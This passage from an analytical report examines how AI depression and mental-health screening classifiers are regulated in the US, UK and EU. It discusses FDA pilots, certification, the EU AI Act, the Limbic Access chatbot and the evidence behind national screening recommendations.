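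The paper suggests a voluntary master file for models that belong to another company. The developer of a language model would give the FDA confidential information about the model's training, known failures and update policy, and device makers could refer to the file with permission. This could help the maker of a depression screener describe its algorithm. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. The FDA recognises that model developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

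Responses differ on who should be responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the two scales "a meaningful conceptual advance" but wants them refined. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). At the 2025 committee meeting, Andrew Trister of the health-technology company Verily said that the organisations that deploy AI currently bear the liability in most cases.

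### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The paper's most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for a gradual decline in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain authorisation and has lobbied for this change, argues that a study done before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as long as the product is in use and can catch failures nobody predicted. Kintsugi's experience lends some support to the point about cost. At the committee meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, who developed a therapy chatbot, proposed that developers test their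 models continually while the FDA audits how they do it.

Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the same meeting that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He wanted companies to show, before authorisation, how they would handle declining performance, and worried that authorisation could then shield them from claims by people their products had harmed. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change constantly. Lenz adds that the FDA has long had a policy allowing this kind of trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to use it.

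There is little agreement about monitoring even for existing AI devices. In an earlier FDA consultation, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new universal requirements, according to Healthcare Dive.

Monitoring a screening classifier after sale is a poor way to measure its sensitivity. Clinicians assess the people it flags, so a company can find out how many of the flags were correct, but nobody routinely assesses the people it does not flag. In a clinic with 10% prevalence, a tool with 85% sensitivity and specificity misses the condition in about one in 50 of the people it leaves unflagged. If staff interviewed 100 unflagged patients, they would expect to find two missed cases. If sensitivity fell to 70%, they would expect about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A screener's sensitivity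 therefore needs a proper study before sale, while monitoring can show whether the number of flags, or the share that are correct, has changed.

### Reaching patients before authorisation

In December 2025, the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). It is linked to ACCESS, a new payment scheme for treating chronic conditions under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. A company in the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while the company collects data on how its device performs in use. These requirements also include the FDA's rules on informed consent and ethics review in research, which Mondaq cites as 21 CFR Parts 50 and 56.

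The FDA's pilot will accept up to ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety, according to *Access Unlocked Part 2*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt. Their products must pose no serious risk and must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision. Health services must obtain enhanced consent from patients who use the products.

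By 21 August 2026, the FDA had chosen four companies for its digital device pilot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Two work on mental health. SonderMind is developing an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, for use with therapy or medication. Limbic, which makes the NHS referral chatbot Limbic Access, is developing a voice agent that uses generative AI to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. Less than a year earlier, the advisory committee had warned that a prescription therapy chatbot could miss signs of danger or give unsafe advice, and had asked for trials with strong comparison groups before such a product went on sale.

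Neither product is a depression screener. The pilot is for treatment, so a tool that only screened would probably not qualify, but a company might include a classifier in a treatment app. The glucose programme from Dexcom, the first company in the pilot, helps screen for diabetes as well as manage it.

Supporters expect the pilot to bring useful products to patients sooner and give companies the evidence they need for authorisation and payment. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) was more sceptical when the FDA announced the pilot, because the agency had given little concrete detail about what companies would gain. The evidence may also be hard to interpret because people in mental-health studies often improve on a placebo, as the FDA noted in its 2025 briefing. Trials therefore usually assign some participants at random to a comparison treatment. If patients using one of these products feel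 better after three months, data from those patients alone will not show whether the product helped.

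## Obtaining certification in the United Kingdom and the European Union

In Great Britain and the EU, the manufacturer of a screening classifier either certifies the device itself or pays an independent organisation to do so, called an approved body in Great Britain and a notified body in the EU. No government agency there reviews the classifier before it goes on sale, whereas in the United States the FDA does.

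### Self-declaration and independent review

A company with a class I device compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the device meets the legal requirements, and registers. It can then put the UKCA mark (for Great Britain) or the CE mark (for the EU) on the product. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the mark goes on, although the regulator can ask for it later.

For devices in class IIa and above, a UK approved body or EU notified body audits the company's quality system and examines its technical files. EU law lets the notified body examine only a sample of class IIa files, with at least one representative device from each category. A company with several similar products may therefore sell some whose files no outsider has examined. An EU certificate lasts up to five years, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz (2026), and the notified body audits the company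 at least once a year during that time.

The MHRA currently accepts EU certificates in Great Britain, within time limits, so a manufacturer can use a CE mark to sell in both markets. The EU does not accept the UKCA mark.

The EU had 51 certifiers, known as notified bodies, by October 2025, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Manufacturers choose and pay their certifier, which could tempt it to be lenient. This is one reason national authorities supervise certifiers. Manufacturers tend to complain about unpredictable costs and delays. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes new EU rules on price quotations and timelines, which will not cover contracts signed before 25 February 2027. Notified bodies have questioned whether they have the resources to comply.

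The EU and Great Britain make much less of this process public than the FDA does. The FDA's public summary for Canvas Dx, for example, shows that the device gave no result for 68% of children. The EU requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices, and Great Britain has no equivalent requirement. A clinic that buys a class IIa text screener can check that the screener is certified, but has to ask the company for the accuracy figures behind the certificate.

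### What the technical file contains

The file has six main parts. International standards cover the first four. These standards are voluntary, but reviewers expect a company to follow them or justify a different approach.

| Part | What the company documents | Example for a text screener |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system (ISO 13485) | Procedures for design, suppliers, complaints and corrections | How the company learns that a supplier has changed its language model |
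| Risk management (ISO 14971) | Foreseeable harms and the measures against them | What protects a suicidal patient whom the tool does not flag |
| Software life cycle (IEC 62304) | Requirements, design, tests, known faults and versions | Whether the company can recreate the exact version it tested |
| Usability (IEC 62366-1) | Tests with the intended users | Whether clinicians assume that an unflagged patient is safe |
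| Clinical evaluation | Evidence that the device works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Accuracy against a diagnostic interview |
| Surveillance plan | How the company will collect and act on information after sale | How the company will look for missed cases |

If the risk analysis shows that a patient could die after a falsely reassuring result, the software may fall into the strictest safety class of the life-cycle standard, which requires more detailed design and test records. The usability tests then need to check whether clinicians notice the tool's warnings about its limits, and the surveillance plan needs a way to detect such cases.

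Most of the file concerns how the company works. A company can keep perfect records even if its classifier cannot detect depression, so the clinical evaluation is the most important part for judging accuracy.

After certification, the company has to review every change to the product, including those that originate outside the company, and decide whether each is significant enough to affect the device's regulatory status. For example, if a screener depends on another firm's language model and that firm replaces the model, the screener's maker is responsible for checking that the screener still works.

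### The three parts of a clinical evaluation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to "specify and justify the level of clinical evidence" their devices need. *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) explains how to do this for software. It was published by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of representatives of the EU's member states, and is not legally binding. The guidance describes three components of clinical evidence, which the MDCG adopted from an international forum of regulators.

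**Valid clinical association** means that the output has a well-founded link with the condition, one that the medical community accepts or peer-reviewed research describes. A PHQ-9 total easily meets this requirement. It would be harder to show such a link for a text classifier that relies on how often people write "I", since that marker seems weak or absent in some groups and languages. The makers of a neural network may not know which features of the text it uses. The MDCG lets companies use results from patients to support the link, but the same study may then be the evidence for both the link and the claim of accuracy.

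**Technical performance** means that the software reliably computes the intended output from its input. For a text screener, the company might check that the same message always gets the same score, and that the tool handles misspellings and very short messages. The company can use software tests, curated databases or existing patient records for these checks.

**Clinical performance** means that the output is clinically relevant when the intended users apply the tool to the intended patients. The company should test the tool in its target population, under its conditions of use and with every group of intended users. It can report measures such as sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and confidence intervals. The MDCG also expects companies to consider repeating this validation for each new release, or to record why they did not.

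A company has to support each of its claims separately. The MDCG gives the example of an app that uses a phone's sensors to measure sleep quality and also predicts whether a breathing device will help someone with sleep apnoea. Published research links the app's sleep measurements with well-being, but does not establish that sleep quality predicts the success of treatment. The company therefore needs new evidence for the prediction. Similarly, a chatbot company that has good evidence for its PHQ-9 form cannot use that evidence to support a classifier that infers suicide risk from free text.

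The required type of study is less clear. According to the MDCG, a prospective study may be necessary if the software predicts a patient's future or affects decisions about their care, as a depression screener does. But the MDCG suggests a retrospective study of existing data for the sleep app, which also makes a prediction. For software that finds organs and abnormalities in scans, it accepts a usability assessment along with the other two components. Finding an organ in a scan is a much better-defined task than finding depression in a message, so a reviewer should require more evidence for a text screener, but the guidance does not oblige them to.

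### Whether the law requires external validation

EU and British device law both require sufficient evidence, and the reviewer judges what is sufficient. Neither explicitly requires external validation or sets a minimum dataset.

The MDCG's closest equivalent is "generalisability", which it defines as the ability to extend performance on a particular set of data to the broader intended population. It lists this among 16 example characteristics of technical performance. It says a company that finds a gap may need to demonstrate generalisability with real-life datasets. It also suggests asking whether the dataset was appropriate and current, whether the statistical approach could support the conclusion, and whether anyone had a conflict of interest.

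A model can be tested in its target population without being externally validated. Karlin and colleagues tested their voice model only on calls held back from one American health plan. A company that wanted to sell such a model to similar plans in Europe might argue that the callers resembled its intended patients. A lenient reviewer might accept the held-back calls as sufficient, but a strict one would ask for results from another plan, in the language and country of intended use.

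No rule prevents a notified body from certifying a tool tested on only 50 people with depression. A sample that small leaves a wide margin of error on the tool's sensitivity, and two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about whether it is enough.

There is a case for leaving this to judgement, because a single minimum would be too high for some rare conditions and too low for a tool meant for many languages, and companies might treat it as a target. A reviewer could still require every company to state its margin of error and test its tool at a site that played no part in development, or explain why it had not. Such a rule would suit the common specifications that the Commission can set for a type of device.

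### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies alongside medical device law. An AI device is high-risk under the Act if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Rule 11 puts almost all mental-health software in class IIa or above, where this assessment is required, so nearly every screening classifier sold as a device in the EU will be high-risk.

Under the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make the system log its operation, give users adequate instructions, allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Much of this overlaps with the technical file required for a medical device. The data requirements in Article 10 of the Act go further than device law.

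Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people on whom the system will be used and, where relevant, the setting. A company would struggle to show that Reddit posts, labelled by the forum they appeared in, are representative of messages to an NHS-style referral service. It would also have to explain why PHQ-9 labels, which disagree with a diagnostic interview for about 15% of people, are accurate enough.

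Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum number of people or require data from an outside site. Clinicians may also misread the Act's terms. In the Act, "validation data" are used to tune a model during development, while "testing data" are used for an independent evaluation of the system before it goes on sale.

Developers of text tools built on a large language model may face fewer data requirements, because Article 10 applies only to the testing data if developing a system involves no model training. A company that writes a prompt for someone else's language model could argue that it has trained nothing. A regulator might answer that the model inside the product was trained, and it is unclear which argument would prevail.

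*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. The FDA's proposed master file for language models, by contrast, would be voluntary.

The amendments also let companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Companies must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it afterwards. This removes one obstacle to measuring a tool's sensitivity in each ethnic group, but companies still need data from people with the condition in each group.

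Notified bodies gain powers that could matter more than the wording of Article 10. They can get full access to the training and testing data where they need it, demand further tests, and run their own tests if the company's are unsatisfactory. If the training data fail the requirements, the company must retrain the model before applying again. A reviewer with this access could check whether the same patient appears in both the training and the test data, an overlap that can easily go unnoticed in a written report. The EU will designate notified bodies by the technologies they are competent to assess, with separate codes for text data and generative AI.

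The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for AI medical devices by a year, from August 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product laws already give equivalent protection |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies already working under device law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
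| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start to apply to AI medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

A classifier already on sale before August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption ends in 2030 for tools intended for public authorities, which may include some public health services. A private clinic could use an older, unchanged tool indefinitely without the maker having to show that its data were representative. The exemption also gives companies a reason to put products on the market before August 2028 and then avoid major improvements.

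### The proposed revision of EU device law

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the Medical Device Regulation. The Council of the EU's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, describes shortages of devices and the withdrawal of some critical ones after the current rules were introduced. Three of the proposed changes could affect screening classifiers.

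The Commission wants to amend Rule 11 to match the class of software more closely to clinical risk and keep software that has little effect on patients out of the high classes, one of its officials told a meeting, according to RAPS. The change may be small in practice. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would still be at least class IIa. That would suit a depression screener, since a wrong result can delay treatment, but the maker of a PHQ-9 calculator would probably want a lower class.

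Certificates would no longer have to expire after five years. Notified bodies would review devices periodically, in proportion to their risk. This would save companies a costly recertification, and a fixed expiry date has no particular connection with when a model starts to fail. But a classifier's accuracy can change while its code stays the same, so the reviews would have to cover recent results from patients as well as paperwork.

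The most disputed change would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Device law would become the main framework, and the Commission could add AI requirements to it. The EU has already made a similar change for machinery. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament also wanted to do this for devices in the 2026 amendments, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules. By June, several governments supported making this change through the revision of device law instead.

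Manufacturers want a single procedure, and the two laws do overlap, but the Standing Committee of European Doctors, CPME (2026), argues that the Act already provides for simplification where they overlap, and that further guidance could help companies without changing the law again. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the governments' plans would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Some of those companies are notified bodies and earn money from such checks, so the warning about fewer checks is partly self-interested.

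For text classifiers, the important question is whether the Commission would copy Article 10 of the AI Act into device law, because that article contains the EU's clearest binding requirement for representative data. If device law replaced the AI Act for these tools without an equivalent rule, only non-binding guidance would cover generalisability.

The existing rules remain in force, so a company that applies for certification now should plan for them. RAPS reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee has approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's text. National governments adopted their common position on 8 December 2026, but the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final version.

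### British plans

The MHRA is replacing Great Britain's device rules, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, in stages. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents came into force in June 2025. New rules on what makers must do before sale are still to come. In 2022, the government said it would classify software according to the risk categories of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. That would probably move many triage tools out of class I, so their makers would need certification from an approved body for the first time.

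In 2025, the MHRA also set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. The commission's work could affect how companies update their models and who is responsible when a tool causes harm, but its advice is not law, so manufacturers must still meet the current requirements.

The MHRA and NICE began the second phase of their joint project on mental health in May 2026, which will run until autumn 2028. The project holds meetings where developers can discuss problems such as classification and monitoring after sale. Its most concrete result so far is the planned British standard for clinical studies, which went out for public consultation in June 2026. The standard will cover control groups, sample characteristics, measures of safety, effectiveness and engagement, and the length of follow-up.

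Those topics fit a therapy app better than a screening tool. A study of a screening tool also needs an independent reference diagnosis, enough participants who have the condition, and a way to handle indeterminate results. If the standard does not cover these requirements, makers of screening tools will still have to negotiate them with their approved body.

### Limbic Access

The referral chatbot Limbic Access has been through both British routes. Limbic first sold it as a class I device, which required no outside review, and announced class IIa certification in January 2023. In *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*, Carrington (2023) wrote for the company that the chatbot could predict mental-health disorders with 93% accuracy and that it had earned its new status for "clinical effectiveness, safety and risk management". Surrey and Borders Partnership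 (2023), an NHS trust that used the chatbot, repeated the second claim on its website. Certification means that an approved body found the company's evidence sufficient for the device's stated purpose, which is a weaker endorsement than this wording suggests.

The meaning of 93% depends on how the company calculated it. The chatbot chooses among eight common disorders. If every patient had exactly one of them and the company scored a separate yes-or-no answer for each disorder, a program that always answered "no" would be right seven times out of eight, or 87.5%, without identifying anyone's disorder. A score of 93% would then be a modest achievement. Picking the single correct disorder for 93% of patients would be extraordinary, since pairs of psychiatrists often agree less closely.

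If a study compares a chatbot's suggestions with labels that therapists gave after reading them, agreement could be high because the therapists followed the chatbot. Clinical experts advising NICE suggested a better test of the information that such chatbots collect: comparing the labels from a service's initial assessment with those from a recognised gold-standard assessment.

#### Studies of services that use it

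NICE considered ten sources of evidence on Limbic Access for its 2025 appraisal, including two large peer-reviewed studies, a validation study, two evaluations by the company, a survey of practitioners and an analysis of user feedback. Most of the information on the chatbots it appraised came from the companies or from papers whose authors were mostly affiliated with them. The committee did not think this invalidated the results, but it stressed the need for independent research.

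The peer-reviewed studies were large but observational. Rollwage and colleagues (2023) analysed data on 64,862 patients at nine NHS services and found that use of the chatbot was associated with shorter assessments, shorter waits, fewer dropouts and better recovery rates. Habicht and colleagues (2024) studied referrals of 129,400 patients and found that referrals rose by 15% at services that introduced the chatbot and by 6% at comparison services. Referrals of people from ethnic minorities rose by 29% at services with the chatbot.

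The comparison services make the second result more convincing than a before-and-after count. But nobody assigned the chatbot to services at random, and a service that adopts new software may also be advertising more or reorganising its staff. More referrals from under-represented groups would be a benefit even if the chatbot's suggested labels were useless, so the increase is not evidence that the labels are accurate.

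#### What NICE decided

NICE's three-year recommendation also covers Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, a chatbot that collects questionnaire scores and flags people for a clinician to review. The chatbot is in class I, so Wysa certified it without an approved body. NICE received no comparative data or published studies on it, only users' experiences that the company supplied, but still judged the overall quality of the evidence for the two products broadly comparable.

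NICE appraised both tools only as ways to collect information and did not assess Limbic Access's suggestions about what is wrong with the patient. The approved body's review of Limbic Access is confidential, so neither process has given the public an independent assessment of how accurate those suggestions are.

Limbic's chatbot needs to produce only a small health benefit to justify its licence fee, according to a calculation by NICE's external assessors. Limbic charges services £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, depending on volume. Even if the chatbot saved no time, it would be worth the fee if each referral produced 0.0003 of a quality-adjusted life year, a measure in which 1 is a year in full health. That is less than three hours of full health, worth £6 at the £20,000 per year that NICE used. The calculation leaves out the costs of training, promotion and digital safety checks, and the cost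 of the safety checks can be significant.

A peer-reviewed study reported a time saving of 12.7 minutes per assessment. Services are not expected to shorten appointments. The clinical experts said therapists would use the time to discuss patients' problems with them in more detail, which might lead to better treatment decisions, though NICE still wants evidence that it does.

NICE considered the risk low because the chatbots do not make clinical judgements independently of a professional. Experts worried, however, that an algorithm might present information selectively and lead a clinician towards the wrong diagnosis. The committee noted that chatbots may misinterpret people who speak English as an additional language, and it lacked evidence about what happens to people whom services refer elsewhere. The companies said their products do not automatically exclude anyone.

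In the government's Digital Marketplace catalogue, Limbic advertises that its software helps clinicians prioritise high-risk patients (*Limbic Access AI conversational chatbot for mental health e-triage*). This is a screening function, and its most serious error is failing to flag a high-risk patient. If staff contact flagged patients first, a missed patient may wait in the ordinary queue. In NICE's survey of people who had used NHS Talking Therapies, 64% had waited less than three months for an assessment, and many of the others may have waited longer. To measure how often the software misses high-risk patients, a service would have to assess a sample of unflagged patients promptly and count how many were at high risk. NICE's list of evidence to collect covers the quality of the information, clinicians' decisions, staff time, users' feedback and costs, but does not specifically include the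 number of high-risk patients missed.

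## What clinical and screening bodies ask for beyond accuracy

Screening helps people only if it finds a condition that would otherwise have gone unnoticed and they then get effective care, so a classifier can be accurate and certified and still leave patients no better off. Bodies that decide whether to recommend screening therefore ask what happens to patients after the tool flags them, which an accuracy study cannot show.

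### From a correct flag to a healthier patient

Among the same 1,000 clinic patients, 100 of whom have depression, a tool with 85% sensitivity and specificity flags 220 people, 85 of them correctly. Clinicians would have noticed some of those 85 anyway. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American clinicians on preventive care, reports in *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) that clinicians identify only 50% of patients with major depression. At that rate, about 42 of the 85 would be found only by the tool.

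Some of the 42 will not get care. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 research survey, *Screening for depression in adults*, cites a study of over 60,000 people in which 70% of those who screened positive had received an antidepressant, a referral or other follow-up within eight weeks. At that rate, about 30 of the 42 would get some follow-up. According to the American panel, the antidepressant fluoxetine multiplies the odds of remission by 1.46. If 30% of people would reach remission on a placebo, about 38% would on fluoxetine, so treating 30 people would produce two or three extra remissions.

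This estimate is rough and probably too low, because undiagnosed people do not get even a placebo, and some would do better with psychotherapy. But it shows that getting more people into treatment would help more than improving the tool's sensitivity. Treating all 42 people would add about one remission per 1,000 patients, while raising sensitivity from 85% to 95% would add about 0.3.

### The classic criteria

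Screening bodies still build on ten principles that Wilson and Jungner set out for the World Health Organization in 1968, and only one of those principles concerns how well the test works.

| Principle | An automated depression screener |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Met |
| An accepted treatment exists | Met for major depression, uncertain for mild cases |
| Services can diagnose and treat the people found | Depends on local waiting times |
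| The condition has a recognisable early stage | Partly met |
| A suitable test exists | Open until the tool passes an external validation against interviews |
| People find the test acceptable | Harder for software that reads messages than for a form people choose to fill in |
| Doctors understand how the condition develops | Weak for mild depression |
| Doctors agree on whom to treat | Partly met, since a tool's threshold may not match treatment guidelines |
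| The cost is in proportion to other health spending | Testing is cheap, but follow-up is not |
| Screening is a continuing process | Easy for software, but nobody knows the best interval |

The early stage is a problem for screening because mild symptoms are common and often do not get worse. The UK National Screening Committee's survey puts subthreshold depression (symptoms that fall short of a diagnosis) at around 11% of the general population. These people are about three times as likely as others to develop a more severe disorder, but some studies suggest that only 10% to 12% of them do. A sensitive classifier would flag many people in this group, and some would get a label and treatment they did not need.

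Software can score every message a patient sends, far more often than a clinic could give a questionnaire, but each score is another chance to flag a healthy person by mistake. If a tool with 85% specificity tested a healthy person four times and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 48%. The real figure would be lower, because a tool that misclassifies someone once will often do so again for the same reason, but continuous screening still needs a much higher specificity than a yearly questionnaire.

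### What the national bodies recommend

| | US Preventive Services Task Force | UK National Screening Committee | Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression in adults | Recommends screening (2023) | Recommends against (2020, under review in 2026) | Strongly recommends against (2025) |
| During pregnancy and after birth | Recommends screening for depression (2023) | Recommends against screening for mental-health conditions (2026) | Recommends against screening for depression, conditionally (2022) |
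| Anxiety in adults | Recommends screening under 65, finds too little evidence for older people (2023) | Outside its depression recommendation | Outside its depression guideline |
| Suicide risk in adults | Finds too little evidence (2023) | Outside its depression recommendation | Outside its depression guideline |

All of this advice concerns people without recognised symptoms, so it does not apply to a tool that sorts patients who have already asked for help.

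The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) gives its advice to screen for depression a grade of B, which here means moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. Its advice to screen adults under 65 for anxiety was its first on that subject, according to Healio's *USPSTF finalizes recommendations on depression, anxiety, suicide risk screening in adults* (2023). The American College of Preventive Medicine (2026) supports depression screening from the age of 12 and wants every primary-care practice to have systems for accurate diagnosis, referral and treatment.

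Of the people who die by suicide, 83% had seen a primary-care clinician in the previous year, but only 24% had a mental-health diagnosis on record in the month before death, which is a reason to look for suicide risk in primary care. The US Preventive Services Task Force found only one trial of screening. It enrolled 443 people who had already screened positive for depression, lasted two weeks and recorded one suicide attempt. Treatment trials showed no clear benefit. Across 12 trials with 14,573 people at increased risk, those offered a prevention programme had 0.94 times the odds of an attempt (confidence interval 0.73 to 1.22). A better classifier would not resolve this, because nobody has shown that the available treatments prevent attempts in the people it would find.

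The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) gave four reasons for its 2020 decision against screening adults for depression: the test would wrongly flag many people, screening might not reduce the harm from depression, treating mild depression might not prevent severe depression, and nobody knew how well British services were identifying and managing the condition. The committee's *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026) proposes to stop reviewing the subject until important new evidence appears. The consultation closed on 3 August 2026. In June 2026, the committee again rejected screening for mental-health conditions during and after pregnancy. According to its *Minutes published of UK NSC June 2026 meeting* (2026), there was plenty of research but little on any individual test, and the tests did not predict illness well.

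**Canada** has the firmest advice. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Recommendations on screening adults for depression with a screening tool* (2025) opposes giving all adults a questionnaire with a cut-off score, including those at higher risk because of childhood trauma or family history. It estimates that the PHQ-9, at a threshold of 10, would flag 22 of every 100 adults, 9 of them correctly, and miss 2 cases. It advises clinicians to instead ask patients about their well-being in ordinary conversation and use their judgement. The task force's advice on screening during pregnancy and the year after birth is only conditional, because the evidence was very uncertain (Lang, Colquhoun and colleagues, *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period*, 2022).

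### The trials

*Screening for depression among the general adult population* (Beck, Hamel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence for the Canadian panel, with strict rules for which trials to include. Researchers had to assign people to groups before screening them. No more than 20% of participants could already have known or treated depression. People with depression had to have access to the same care in both groups, since otherwise a benefit might come from extra care rather than from screening. Three trials qualified out of 7,638 records. The British survey, which covered research since August 2019, also found three studies, including an American trial that the Canadian review had included.

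| Study | Participants | Screening | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODIACS-QoL, United States | 1,500 people after a heart attack or unstable angina | PHQ-8, with or without a treatment programme | No difference in quality of life or depression after 18 months |
| Osteoarthritis trial, UK | 1,412 people aged 45 and over | GPs' software prompted two questions about depression | No clear difference in depression after 12 months |
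| Postnatal trial, Hong Kong | 462 mothers of two-month-old babies | Questionnaire for new mothers | 41% lower risk of scoring as depressed four months later |
| Stroke trial, Netherlands | 531 people | Nurse consultation that included emotional screening | No difference in depression, tiny gain on one of several quality-of-life measures |
| Health-check study, Taiwan | 9.9 million people aged 40 and over | Two questions at a health check | 7% lower rate of psychiatric hospital admission, no overall difference in suicide |

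The American heart trial is the strongest of these. It assigned about 500 people to each of three groups: screening with a report to the person's doctor, the same plus a treatment programme, and no screening. After 18 months, the average PHQ-8 score was 3.6 in both screened groups and 3.7 in the unscreened group. Beck and colleagues left out the group with the treatment programme because it got extra care, but even that care made no visible difference.

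Those averages hide a problem, however. Most participants were never depressed, so screening could not have improved their scores. In the 1,000-patient clinic, suppose that treatment lowers the score of each of the 42 newly found people by 5 points, which is generous. The average for the whole clinic falls by only 0.21 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a trial needs approximately:

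people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of 4.2 points, as in the heart trial, that comes to about 6,300 people per group, twelve times as many as the heart trial had. Its confidence interval ran from an improvement of about 0.6 points to a worsening of about 0.4, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit for a few people.

The Hong Kong result is the most favourable, but Beck and colleagues rate its certainty as very low. Screening identified probable depression in 73 of 231 women, while ordinary clinical assessment identified it in 14 of the other 231. The researchers then used the screening questionnaire again to measure the outcome, and the women knew which group they were in. On the raw figures, screening prevented one case of depression for every 11 women screened, or one for every 25 after adjustment for the questionnaire's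 false positives. The osteoarthritis trial lost many of its screened participants, and its main purpose was to study pain.

The Taiwanese study compared people who attended a health check with similar people who had not yet attended, without randomly assigning them. Those who attend may be healthier or readier to seek help. Screened people were 63% more likely to start treatment for depression, so the screening did change care. Suicide was more common in the screened group among people aged 65 and over, but differences between the groups could also explain this.

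The American panel relied on a larger set of 17 trials with 18,437 participants. Across eight of them, screening programmes reduced the odds of depression about six months later by 40%. If 20% of the comparison group were depressed at that point, about 13% of the screened group would be. Among people with high scores at the start, the odds of remission were 1.58 times as high with screening as without it. Average symptom scores, however, did not clearly improve (a difference of 1 point, with a confidence interval from a 2.3-point improvement to a 0.3-point worsening). Women made up 93% of the participants, partly because seven of the trials involved pregnant women or new mothers.

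### Why the panels disagree

Stevermer and Cronk (2026) point out in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?* that the American and Canadian panels included only one trial in common, the Hong Kong trial. The American panel excluded the heart and osteoarthritis trials because their patients were not typical of primary care. The Canadian panel excluded the other 16 trials that the American panel included, mostly because of their design. Only four of the American panel's 17 trials had an unscreened comparison group. In the other 13, everyone filled in the questionnaire, but only one group's clinicians saw the results.

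Stevermer and Cronk think this widens the question only slightly, from whether screening helps to whether sending clinicians the results helps. They argue that patients care about lower rates of depression and more remissions, and that it is reasonable to choose trials pragmatically when strict rules leave almost none. Stevermer was a member of the American panel at the time.

The Canadian panel's best argument is that most of the American trials combined screening with other help, such as care managers or staff training. Any improvement in patients might have come from that extra help, which a service could give to people it already knows are depressed. Screening everyone takes clinicians' time away from those patients. Brett Thombs, a prominent researcher on depression screening, left the panel while it was preparing the guideline but stayed on as an adviser. He declared an intellectual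 interest and took no part in the discussion of the recommendation or the vote.

False positives are also more common than the usual calculation suggests, because screening can help only people whose depression is undiagnosed. Shaughnessy, summarising a 2021 review by Thombs and others, gives an estimate for a practice where 5% of patients have undiagnosed depression. The PHQ-9 would flag 18 of every 100 patients, and only four of them would have undiagnosed depression.

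The panels also place the burden of proof differently. The American panel does not consider costs, while the Canadian panel's policy is to recommend strongly against a new service if its costs are certain and its benefits unproven. Under that policy, it made a "strong" recommendation against screening on evidence it rated as very low in certainty. The word "strong" can mislead because it describes the advice, not the evidence that screening fails.

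Both positions are defensible because they concern different questions. The American trials suggest that screening combined with organised care can help, at least for women, but no trial has convincingly shown that a score alone does. A company that sells a classifier supplies only the score, so the Canadian objection applies fully unless the buyer also pays for the care.

### Whether an AI tool could replace the questionnaire

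None of the three bodies appears to have specified what evidence an AI tool needs to replace a questionnaire in depression screening. Their recommendations discuss questionnaires. The American panel requires further assessment after any positive result but sets no minimum accuracy.

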